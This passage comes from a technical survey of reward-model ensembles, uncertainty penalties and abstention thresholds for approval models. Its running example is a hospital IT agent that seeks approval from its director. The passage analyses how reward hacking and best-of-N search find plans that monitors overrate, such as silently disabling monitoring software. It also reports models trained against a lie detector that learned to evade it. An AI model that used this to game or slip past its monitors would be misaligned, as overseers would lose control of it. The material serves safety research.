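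The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the smaller ones, so it could have shared their errors. A separate language model that had not seen this data also gave higher ratings to the summaries chosen by ensembles whose members had different pretraining. Its ratings on a dialogue task confirmed that ensembles beat single models, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble. Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them. Subtracting their deviation from the average helped slightly, and only with the smaller models on the summary task.

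Eisenstein and colleagues also found five shared errors that survived in ensembles whose members had different pretraining. They trained language models to earn high scores from these ensembles. A dialogue assistant began writing about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original text. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a text with few claims can contain few mistakes. In each case, every member of the ensemble gave the changed output higher scores, so averaging did not prevent the change.

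They explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extend the same trend. For example, suppose five approval models for the hospital's record transfers have learned that larger transfers are more acceptable, and their "approve" logits exceed their "reject" logits by 0.016, 0.018, 0.020, 0.022 and 0.024 per record.

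| Size of transfer | Mean gap | Deviation | Mean minus deviation | Lowest predicted chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 records | 2.0 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 83% |
| 1,000 records | 20 | 3.16 | 16.84 | 99.99999% |

The members disagree ten times as much about the larger transfer, but the mean is also ten times as large, so the mean-minus-deviation rule gives the larger transfer an even higher score than the smaller one. The epistemic part of the entropy is close to zero because every member's probability is close to 1. A separate threshold on the raw deviation would catch this case but not the monitoring step, where the members' scores may not differ at all.

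### How many models an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much shared errors reduce the benefit of adding members. They call the members judges, a term that covers both reward models and language models prompted to grade text. Suppose there are $J$ judges, each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The error of the mean score then has variance

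$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

$J_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective ensemble size, the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the ensemble's. With $\rho = 0.6$, it is $5/3.4$, or about 1.47, for five judges and $100/60.4$, or about 1.66, for 100 judges. Adding more judges cannot raise it above $1/\rho$, which is about 1.67.

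The same model predicts how much the judges will disagree. The average squared distance of their scores from the mean score is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho),$$

provided that no judge is consistently more generous than the others. Adding this to the variance of the mean's error gives exactly $\sigma^2$. Each judge's error therefore has two parts: one that shows up as disagreement and averages out, and one that stays in the mean and is invisible. For five judges with $\sigma^2=1$:

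| Correlation of errors | Effective size | Visible as disagreement | Left in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The judges in the last row disagree least, but their average is the least accurate. A designer cannot detect this from the disagreement of 0.08 alone. Five independent judges with a much smaller error variance of 0.1 would disagree by the same amount, but the error in their average would be 0.02 instead of 0.92.

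Models' errors can be correlated enough to make their agreement unreliable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together provided only as much information as about 2.18 independent judges. Of 1,000 items, all nine were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one item that all nine got wrong. If a system answered only when these judges were unanimous, up to 15% of its answers could be wrong.

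Varying the judges does not reliably make their errors independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model-prompt combinations to check product descriptions. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still did better than any single judge in it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. On one of its two benchmarks, errors were no more correlated within a family than across families, and prompt style made no difference, so counting families is a poor substitute for measuring the correlation.

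### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A designer might hope that a cleverer statistic than the deviation could find shared errors in the judges' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, unless the designer makes further assumptions. The proof takes four steps:

1. Write judge $j$'s score for action $a$ as $r_j(a) = q(a) + e_j(a)$, where $q(a)$ is the overseer's true score and $e_j(a)$ is the judge's error.
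2. Take any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the possible actions. Imagine a second overseer whose true score is $q(a)+h(a)$.
3. Measured against the second overseer, judge $j$'s error is $e_j(a)-h(a)$. The two changes cancel, so the judge's score is the same as before.
4. Every statistic computed from the scores is therefore the same for both overseers, although the judges' shared error differs by $h(a)$.

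Suppose five approval models each give the monitoring step 90 points out of 100. The director might also give it 90, or might give it 0, in which case every model is wrong by 90 points. The models' scores are the same either way, so only information from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

The most direct way to estimate how often the models are wrong together is to ask the overseer. The hospital's director could review a random sample of the actions on which all the models agree, but a sample of reasonable size will usually miss rare errors. If one proposal in 10,000 disables the monitoring, a review of 500 random proposals has only about a 5% chance of including such a proposal.

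Researchers often use a stronger model as the reference instead. When the reference makes a mistake, every judge appears to be wrong by the same amount, so the reference's errors look like errors the judges share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625, but measuring it against one noisy reference gave 1.626. They avoid this by using two references and calculating the covariance between the apparent errors against each. This gave 0.623, but it works only if the two references make independent errors. They looked for such a pair among real models, with discouraging results. Two reward models from different families agreed moderately about answers to school mathematics problems, with a rank correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended questions the correlation was −0.21.

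In their audit of real reward models, four models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5, measured against a fifth model from another family. The fifth model's own mistakes would make this figure too low, while mistakes it shared with the other four would go undetected and make the figure too high.

A second audit avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. For each of 120 test problems, five judges chose among 32 answers written by a small language model. Using their plain average selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. A rule that penalised disagreement scored 10.8%, but the difference could be chance, and no other combination clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the judges had few to find, and the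 result may not carry over to other tasks. Afrin and Shihab also tried to compute a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error for these problems. With 80 pairs of checked answers, the limit was too loose to rule anything out, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

### Epistemic uncertainty and familiar data

Li and colleagues argue that collecting more verdicts makes an ensemble a worse novelty detector, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. With unlimited familiar data, every member would converge on the same model, and the members would agree even on novel inputs. An absence of epistemic uncertainty therefore does not show that an input is familiar.

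They illustrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that kept track of its uncertainty about the weights in its last layer. As the number of familiar training images grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and the classifier became worse at detecting novel images. Eventually it did little better than a model with a single fixed set of weights.

The argument is right about anything that the familiar data settle, but extra data settle only what they vary. One of the methods in *RewardUQ* makes this visible. It calculates the uncertainty of a linear head directly, without training an ensemble. Let $z$ be the features of the action, and let $z^+_i$ and $z^-_i$ be the features of the preferred and rejected options in the $i$-th comparison. In its simplified form, the method uses

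$$u = \sqrt{z^{\top}A^{-1}z}, \qquad A=\lambda I+\sum_i (z^+_i-z^-_i)(z^+_i-z^-_i)^{\top},$$

where $\lambda$ expresses how strongly the designer expects the weights to be near zero. The matrix $A$ plays nearly the same role as the one in the KWIK algorithm for noisy linear rules. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that the options in every comparison differ by 1 in reversibility (R) and not at all in whether they disable the monitoring (M). After 1,000 comparisons, the uncertainty about an action with only feature R is $1/\sqrt{1001}$, or 0.03. After a million it is 0.001. For an action with only feature M, it is 1 in both cases.

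An ensemble can behave in the same way if its training preserves the members' initial differences. Ordinary weight decay erases the weight on M in every member, so the members agree about the monitoring step for no good reason. The ensemble of heads in *RewardUQ* pulls each head towards its own random starting weights, so the members would keep disagreeing about M no matter how many routine verdicts they learned from. Neither method helps if the shared features have already dropped M.

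In *RewardUQ*'s experiments, the linear method did best in most settings, but an ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of underlying language model mattered more than the choice of method. These two methods use frozen features, and both did much better when the features came from a model already trained to predict human preferences. Such training improves predictions on familiar comparisons, but the experiments did not test whether the features keep distinctions that human preferences had never depended on.

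### Where ensembles help

The strongest evidence for ensembles comes from using them to choose which questions to ask, the task on which Gleave and Irving had found no benefit. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a reward model with 100 extra heads. Each head included a small random network that training never changed, which kept the heads different where data were scarce. For each prompt, a language model wrote 16 responses, and the program asked for a verdict on the pair the heads disagreed about most. When the task was to label the sentiment of a comment, for example, the program passed over a pair of "positive" answers and asked about a pair with one "positive" and one "neutral" answer.

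This system needed fewer than 20,000 verdicts to match a standard one that had used 200,000. Disagreement accounted for only part of the gain, because the new system also updated the language model continually as verdicts came in, which was a large improvement by itself. A larger reward model, rather than people, supplied the verdicts. Still, the result suggests that disagreement between heads on a shared language model can be useful, at least when the program can generate new pairs to ask about. Gleave and Irving had themselves warned that choosing from a fixed pool might understate the benefit.

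Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that averaging reward models works under certain conditions. They consider a language model optimised for the average score of $n$ reward models, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. As $n$ grows, its true expected reward approaches that of a language model optimised for the perfect reward, and the gap shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. Going from five reward models to 100 would therefore shrink the bound on the gap by a factor of about 4.5.

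The theorem assumes that scores are bounded, that the reward models are independent draws from some distribution of training runs, and that for every prompt and response the average score over that distribution equals the true reward. A designer can come close to independence by running the same training procedure with new random seeds. The last assumption is much harder to meet because it rules out any error that the procedure tends to repeat. If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from five models to 100 reduces the typical error of the average score by only about 6%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover systematic biases.

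Shared errors matter less when models compare two things than when they assess one. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested language models that simulated users in different countries, and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the models. Much of this common error was the same for every country, so it cancelled when the researchers compared one country with another. Disagreement between the models detected wrong comparisons with an AUROC of about 0.87, and the AUROC for detecting wrong estimates for a single country was 0.16 lower. An approval model could similarly compare each proposed action with a familiar alternative, such as doing nothing. Any tendency to score every action too generously would then cancel. But an error that raised the score of switching off the monitoring software would remain, because it would not change the score of doing nothing.

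## Detection when actions are selected for high predicted approval

Researchers usually test a detector on inputs collected without regard to the approval model's scores. An agent that writes many candidate plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval produces different inputs, because its search favours plans that the approval model overrates. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, a reward model has to be reliable wherever optimisation will search, and accuracy on existing labels does not guarantee that.

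### One missed plan in 10,000

Suppose the hospital agent writes several plans for each task. One plan in 100 contains a step the director would forbid. The detector flags 99% of these, so it misses one plan in 10,000. The approval model happens to score the missed plans highest, perhaps because skipping a safeguard makes a plan faster. The agent discards every flagged plan and carries out the remaining plan with the highest score.

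It therefore carries out a forbidden plan whenever at least one of its $N$ candidates is of the missed kind. If the candidates are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability of this is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{N}.$$

| Candidates per task | Chance of a forbidden plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.16% |
| 512 | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. If it caught 99.9% of forbidden plans instead of 99%, the chance of carrying out a forbidden plan at 10,000 candidate plans would fall to 9.5%, but writing ten times as many plans would raise it back to 63%. The risk also accumulates over tasks. With the 99% detector, an agent that writes 16 plans for each of 1,000 tasks has an 80% chance of carrying out at least one forbidden plan.

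In practice, candidates are rarely independent, because one language model writes them all from the same instructions. If forbidden plans cluster, most tasks will have none and a few will have many, so the chance for a typical task is lower than the formula gives. With or without clustering, the chance is at most $N/10{,}000$ if each candidate has a one-in-10,000 chance of being the missed kind. But an agent that reads the scores of its early plans and writes later ones to score higher can raise that one-in-10,000 chance with every attempt.

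### Why a small average error is weak evidence

The same problem affects the approval model's own accuracy. Suppose the model scores plans from 0 to 100 and is exactly right about all but one in 10,000, which it overrates by 90 points. Its root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, is only 0.9 points. If overrated plans always outscore the others, an agent that takes the highest-scoring of 10,000 randomly drawn plans gets an overrated one 63% of the time, and the model overrates the chosen plan by 57 points on average.

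Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the loss from best-of-N selection can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$ times the root-mean-square error. This can happen because an error confined to one candidate in $N$ can be $\sqrt{N}$ times the root-mean-square error, and a search through $N$ candidates will probably find it.

The loss is much smaller if large errors are extremely rare. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have no heavier tails than a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the selected candidate is overrated by at most $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on average. With $s = 0.9$ and 10,000 candidates, this is 3.9 points instead of 57, although the average squared error is the same. They warn that measuring the variance does not show that the tails are this thin. Their bound also covers an agent that adapts its candidates as it goes, but only if the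 errors still meet the same condition given everything the agent has seen. The condition fails once the agent has discovered what the approval model overrates.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true quality of the selected response either moves in one direction as $N$ grows or changes direction exactly once. Often it rises and then falls. A designer who has true verdicts for a sample of responses can therefore look for the $N$ at which average quality peaks and use that $N$. However, a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 tasks barely changes the average.

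### Spurious high scores

Far from its training data, an approval model could score actions too low as often as too high, but a search for high scores finds the ones scored too high. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call these overestimates "reward delusions". They demonstrated them in a simulated world of two rooms joined by a small doorway, where an agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. They trained a reward model on comparisons of the agent's behaviour, labelled using the true reward. Because the agent spent most of its time inside, the comparisons hardly constrained the scores for the outside room, and the reward model could rate places there above anywhere inside.

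The first agent still behaved well. McKinney and colleagues then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch. Some did better than the first agent, but nearly as many did much worse, earning almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models reduced the spurious peaks in predicted reward, and every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. Averaging worked because the peaks varied from model to model, so it would not remove an error that all five models shared.

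In a second simulation, with a running robot, McKinney and colleagues gave the first agent more training between rounds of comparisons. The first agent improved, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model did worse. This was probably because nearly all the comparisons now showed good behaviour, so the reward model had little information about bad behaviour. A careful hospital agent's records could have the same gap, and the approval model would look accurate as long as the agent stayed careful.

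### Pessimistic scoring

One response is to lower each candidate's score according to how uncertain the model is about it:

$$r_{\text{pess}} = \hat r - \lambda\,\alpha.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted approval, $\alpha$ is a nonnegative uncertainty estimate, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The mean-minus-deviation rule for ensembles has this form, but $\alpha$ can also come from a novelty detector.

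The method limits the agent's loss if, for every candidate, $\lambda\alpha$ is at least as large as the amount by which the model overrates it. The pessimistic score is then never higher than the true score. The chosen candidate's true score is therefore at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the pessimistic score of every other candidate, including the one that is really best. So the agent loses at most the amount by which the pessimistic score underrates the best candidate. The condition fails if the approval model overrates even one plan that the detector scores as familiar, and a large search is likely to find such a plan.

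Pessimistic scoring differs from abstention, as three ways of updating the hospital's servers show. Here $\lambda = 1$.

| Plan | Predicted approval | Uncertainty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update servers one at a time | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Use a new scheduling tool | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Rewrite the startup settings on every server | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary best-of-N selection picks the third plan, and pessimistic scoring picks the second. If the agent had to query the director about any plan with uncertainty above 0.5, it could carry out only the first without asking. Pessimistic scoring always returns some plan, even if all the candidates are strange. A high enough prediction can also outweigh any uncertainty, as it did for the large record transfer. An approval model used for safety therefore needs a point at which it stops ranking plans and abstains.

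The size of the penalty depends on how much protection the designer wants. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it by imagining an adversary who can change the model's beliefs about the true score, but pays a price $\beta$ for moving away from them. The worst case is an effective score of

$$-\beta\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

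where the average is over the scores $r$ that the model considers possible. If these follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. A very high price gives the mean, and a very low one gives the worst possible score.

The bell-curve version can be far too pessimistic when the scores don't follow a bell curve. With $\beta = 0.1$ and five equally likely scores of 4, 3.5, 3, 0.5 and −1, the exact formula gives −0.84, while the bell-curve version gives −16.5, even though the lowest score is −1. Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the model's real uncertainty.

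### Keeping the whole policy near its starting point

Another approach restricts how far training may change the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. The usual version subtracts a penalty for the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the original ones. If $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy under this objective is

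$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose the original policy chooses a harmful action one time in 10,000, and the approval model scores that action 10 points above every alternative. With $\tau = 1$, the trained policy chooses it 69% of the time. With $\tau = 2$, this falls to 1.5%, and with $\tau = 5$ to 0.07%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between training on a flawed reward and training on a perfect one can grow as the reward's error grows or the penalty weakens.

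A stronger penalty does not depend on an uncertainty estimate, so it protects against mistakes that no detector would flag, but it also holds back an excellent rare action exactly as much as a harmful one with the same score. Huang and colleagues use a different measure of divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily, and apply it while selecting among candidates. They prove that their method, unlike best-of-N, does not keep getting worse as $N$ grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object in *From Curiosity to Caution* that such methods are too conservative in practice, since they penalise unusual responses whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

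### The caution method

Yu and colleagues instead penalise individual responses, using a technique that researchers developed to make agents explore. In random network distillation, a second network learns to predict the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised network. Its predictions are good for situations like those it trained on and poor elsewhere, so a large error indicates novelty. An exploring agent earns a bonus for large errors. The caution method subtracts the error from the reward, and replaces the random network with part of the reward model:

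1. A language model writes responses to a set of training questions. Nobody has to label them.
2. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features for these responses, taken after the tenth layer.
3. For a new response, the uncertainty $\alpha$ is the squared distance between the predicted features and the real ones.
4. The program rescales the rewards and the uncertainties to a common range, combines them, and selects the response with the highest pessimistic score.

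In the experiments, a weight of $\lambda = 0$ meant using only the reward model, and $\lambda = 1$ only caution. A language model with three billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The small network trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and other kinds of reasoning (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the best value of $N$ and then at $N = 512$.

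| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the reward model at $N = 512$, and it lost little accuracy as $N$ increased. On BigBench-Hard, selecting by the reward model performed very poorly, and selecting by caution alone was twice as accurate as the combination. The best weight therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is for the task, which a designer may not know for a new kind of task. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at $N = 512$ was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

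The choice of features mattered a great deal. With a random network as the target, as in the original technique, accuracy at $N = 512$ did not exceed 74.9% at any weight. Larger versions of the small network predicted the features about twice as accurately but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they could also predict the features of unusual responses.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that caution filters out badly formatted answers, which probably explains some of the gain. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 responses to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format. Adding caution moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. Filtering by format is useful in a mathematics test, but it would not catch a forbidden command that is properly formatted.

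They also prove that caution helps in a simplified linear model, where the learned reward equals the true reward plus a spurious part that depends only on unfamiliar features. If the spurious part varies as much as the true reward, ordinary best-of-$N$ loses 29% of the best achievable reward on average, however many candidates it chooses from. With caution, the share lost approaches zero as $N$ grows.

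The proof assumes that all of the reward model's errors involve unfamiliar features. A reward model that overrates long answers violates this assumption if long answers are common in the small network's training data, because caution then treats them as familiar. Like Mahalanobis distance, caution also cannot detect anything that the reward model's features leave out, such as the hospital's monitoring software.

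### Training against the detector

Yu and colleagues selected among answers from a fixed language model and did not train a model to earn high pessimistic scores. Training is a harder test because it reinforces whatever the detector misses. If the hospital agent tries a million plans during training, about 100 will be of the kind the detector misses. Each earns a top score, which makes similar plans more likely in later rounds.

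Miao and colleagues trained language models with a novelty penalty. They reduced the reward at every step by a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance, measured in their reward model's compressed features. GPT-4 labeled fewer responses as hacked than without the penalty, and generally judged the responses better than those from training with a KL penalty. For one model, it judged the distance-penalty response better on 57% of requests for help and the KL-penalty response better on 13%, with the rest tied. On harmful requests, the margin was only 30% to 24%.

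These results suggest that a penalty of this kind can remain effective when models are trained against it. However, Miao and colleagues checked for remaining hacking by using the same distance that the models had trained against, and GPT-4's list of known signs. Neither check would reveal a new kind of hacking that stayed close to familiar responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes another signal for use during training. It comes from a reward model that predicts a range of scores, with a wider range for less certain cases.

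A policy that starts close to familiar behaviour may not be safer to train. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) prepared three versions of a language model with increasingly strong penalties for departing from its original behaviour, then trained each against three reward models. The version with the strongest penalty began closest to the reward models' training data, yet they report that it later did the most reward hacking. The evidence is weak, because three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and because predicted reward grew less than true performance for most of the training, which is the opposite of reward hacking.

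The clearest evidence that training can defeat a detector comes from work on lie detection. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that language models trained with a lie detector in the loop became honest when the detector caught nearly all lies, but learned to lie in ways the detector accepted when it caught little more than half. A novelty detector could fail in the same way. The guard models that Feng and colleagues tested caught, on average, well under half of the unfamiliar misbehaviour, even with two novelty detectors added.

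Almost all of the evasive model's answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful ones, and the overall pattern of scores matched neither the honest nor the deceptive examples in the data. A designer who looked only at how many answers the detector flagged would have mistaken this for a success. Comparing the full range of scores with those of known honest answers would have revealed the problem.

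## Abstention thresholds and language-model judges

The designer must choose the value of a confidence score, distance or ensemble spread at which the approval model stops predicting and queries the overseer. They can work out this threshold by weighing the harm of mistakes against the burden of questions, or fit it to verdicts the overseer has already given. The designer can also train a language model to abstain by itself.

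### The cost of asking and the cost of a mistake

The classic rule for setting a threshold comes from C. K. Chow, who studied character-recognition machines in the 1950s. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and $c$ for abstaining, the machine should answer when its probability of being wrong is at most $c$, and abstain otherwise.

An approval model can wrongly approve or wrongly refuse, and the costs are very different. Let $p$ be the probability that the overseer would approve, $a$ the cost of carrying out a forbidden action, $r$ the cost of dropping an acceptable one, and $q$ the cost of a query. Carrying out the action costs $(1-p)a$ on average, dropping it costs $pr$, and asking always costs $q$. As long as queries are cheap compared with both mistakes, the cheapest policy is to

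$$\text{carry out if } p \ge 1-\frac{q}{a}, \qquad \text{drop if } p \le \frac{q}{r}, \qquad \text{query otherwise.}$$

Suppose the loss to the hospital's director is 1 unit for a query, 10 for a needless refusal and 1,000 for a forbidden action. The agent should act without asking only if the probability of approval is at least 99.9%, drop the action if the probability is at most 10%, and ask in between. The vague request to delete duplicate scans has a 55% chance of approval, so the agent should ask the director. The expected loss is 450 units if it carries out the request, 5.5 if it drops the request and 1 if it asks.

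The rule gives the best decision only if $p$ is accurate, and here the model would have to distinguish reliably between 99% and 99.9%. Language models are far less accurate than that about their own judgments. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had four language models judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and accepted only verdicts with a stated probability above 90%. If those probabilities had been accurate, at most 10% of the accepted verdicts would have been wrong, but on MT-Bench, a collection of human comparisons, 18% to 25% were.

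### Coverage and selective error

Coverage is the share of cases that a model answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. The table shows the coverage that two judges reached on MT-Bench when Badshah and colleagues fitted the threshold to a permitted selective error:

| Permitted error | Judge with 7 billion parameters | Judge with 70 billion parameters |
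|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

Even with an error rate of 5%, which would be unacceptable for an agent that runs a hospital's computers, the larger judge left 93% of the cases to people. An overseer's approval may be easier to predict than preferences between chatbot answers, because people often disagree about those. But the steep fall in coverage at low error rates suggests that a cautious approval model may save the overseer little work.

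### Fitting the threshold to past verdicts

Because stated probabilities are unreliable, designers choose the threshold with a calibration set, which consists of cases that the overseer has judged and that the model did not train on. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, start with a very strict threshold and loosen it step by step. At each step they count the $n$ cases that the judge answers and the $k$ errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate:

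$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

This is the highest error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ answers would still occur with probability at least $\delta$. The procedure stops when the bound rises above the permitted error and keeps the last threshold that passed. Suppose the hospital has 500 calibration cases, permits an error rate of 5% and sets $\delta = 0.05$:

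| Minimum confidence | Cases answered | Errors | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 120 | 0 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 380 | 14 | 3.7% | 5.7% |

The designer should choose 0.95, which gives 60% coverage. The observed error at 0.90 is also below 5%, but that may be luck. When Jung and colleagues relied on the observed error alone, GPT-4's judgments of summaries reached the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

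Showing that an error rate is very low requires a large calibration set. Even if the model makes no errors on $n$ answered cases, the upper bound on its error rate is about $3/n$, so supporting a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answered cases with no errors.

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any score into a guarantee by comparing new cases with calibration cases. SCOPE uses a variant that keeps a running total. With a permitted error rate of 10%, each correct accepted verdict subtracts 0.1 from the total and each wrong one adds 0.9. The method picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower, which leaves room for one more error on the next case. Among 300 accepted verdicts it allows 29 errors, while the binomial bound with $\delta = 0.05$ allows about 21. SCOPE can therefore answer more cases, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits the error rate on average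 over possible calibration sets, so the hospital's own set could produce a threshold with an error rate above 10%. The binomial method limits the chance of that to $\delta$.

The published proof for SCOPE also has a gap, because it treats the calibration cases and the new case as interchangeable even after the method has fitted the threshold to the calibration cases alone. For example, if a judge guesses at random and has random confidence, its ten most confident verdicts will all be right in at least one in 1,024 calibration sets. The total then reaches −1 and the method accepts some verdicts, half of which will be wrong. The flaw seems to matter little for a useful judge with many calibration cases. In the experiments, which used 1,000 calibration cases and a target error of 10%, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

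### Exchangeability

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the later cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined list is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition. An error rate measured on the calibration cases is then evidence about the error rate on the later ones. The guarantees hold even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge has to abstain more often.

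The guarantee covers the error rate across all accepted cases, not for each case or kind of case. If one proposal in 10,000 disables the hospital's monitoring software and the model approves every such proposal, the selective error rises by less than 0.02 percentage points, so the guarantee can still hold while the agent switches off the monitoring every time it tries.

An agent's proposals also tend to violate exchangeability, because they depend on earlier verdicts and on any search for high scores, and because the agent may start on new kinds of work.

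Suppose the hospital uses the threshold of 0.95, and 5% of later proposals are of a new kind about which the model is always confident and always wrong. Out of 1,000 proposals:

| | Proposals | Answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 950 | 570 | 11.4 |
| New kind | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 61.4 |

The error among accepted cases is 9.9%, although the calculated upper bound was 3.9%. A new kind of proposal would push the error above the bound if it made up just over 1% of all proposals. A calibration set of 50,000 cases from the same source would bring the bound closer to 2% but leave the error at 9.9%. The director would see no warning, because coverage rises from 60% to 62% and the number of queries falls slightly.

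### Judges that escalate

Jung and colleagues apply their method to a chain of three language models. A cheap model judges first, and if it is not confident enough, the case goes to a stronger one. To estimate confidence, they show the model examples of individual people's preferences, ask it to predict each person's verdict, and average the predictions. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. They calibrate each model on the cases the earlier ones left unanswered and allow each a third of the permitted failure probability.

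| Source | Human verdicts on | Target agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% |
| Jung and colleagues | chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% |
| Badshah and colleagues, 70-billion judge | chatbot answers (Chatbot Arena) | 90% | 58.3% |
| Badshah and colleagues, 70-billion judge | varied comparisons (RewardBench) | 90% | 93.5% |

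The chain used 500 calibration cases and met its target in about 91% of random splits, as expected with $\delta = 0.1$. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people on about 78% of the ChatArena comparisons. The chain escalates only to stronger models, so a case gets no verdict if GPT-4 is not confident either. An approval model would send those cases to the overseer.

The cases that the chain left unanswered were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on them, compared with 90.2% on the cases it answered. A designer would want the chain to abstain on familiar borderline cases, where the overseer's verdict is hard to predict. The difference in agreement is evidence that the confidence score tracks label uncertainty, but it does not show that the score would flag a new kind of case.

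Later methods mostly try to raise coverage. SCOPE presents each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities, so if a judge simply favours the first answer, the average is near 50% and the judge abstains. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) optionally defers a pair to human review when the judge is not confident. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first produces a shortlist that contains the best response with high probability, then picks a single response only if a further test certifies the choice.

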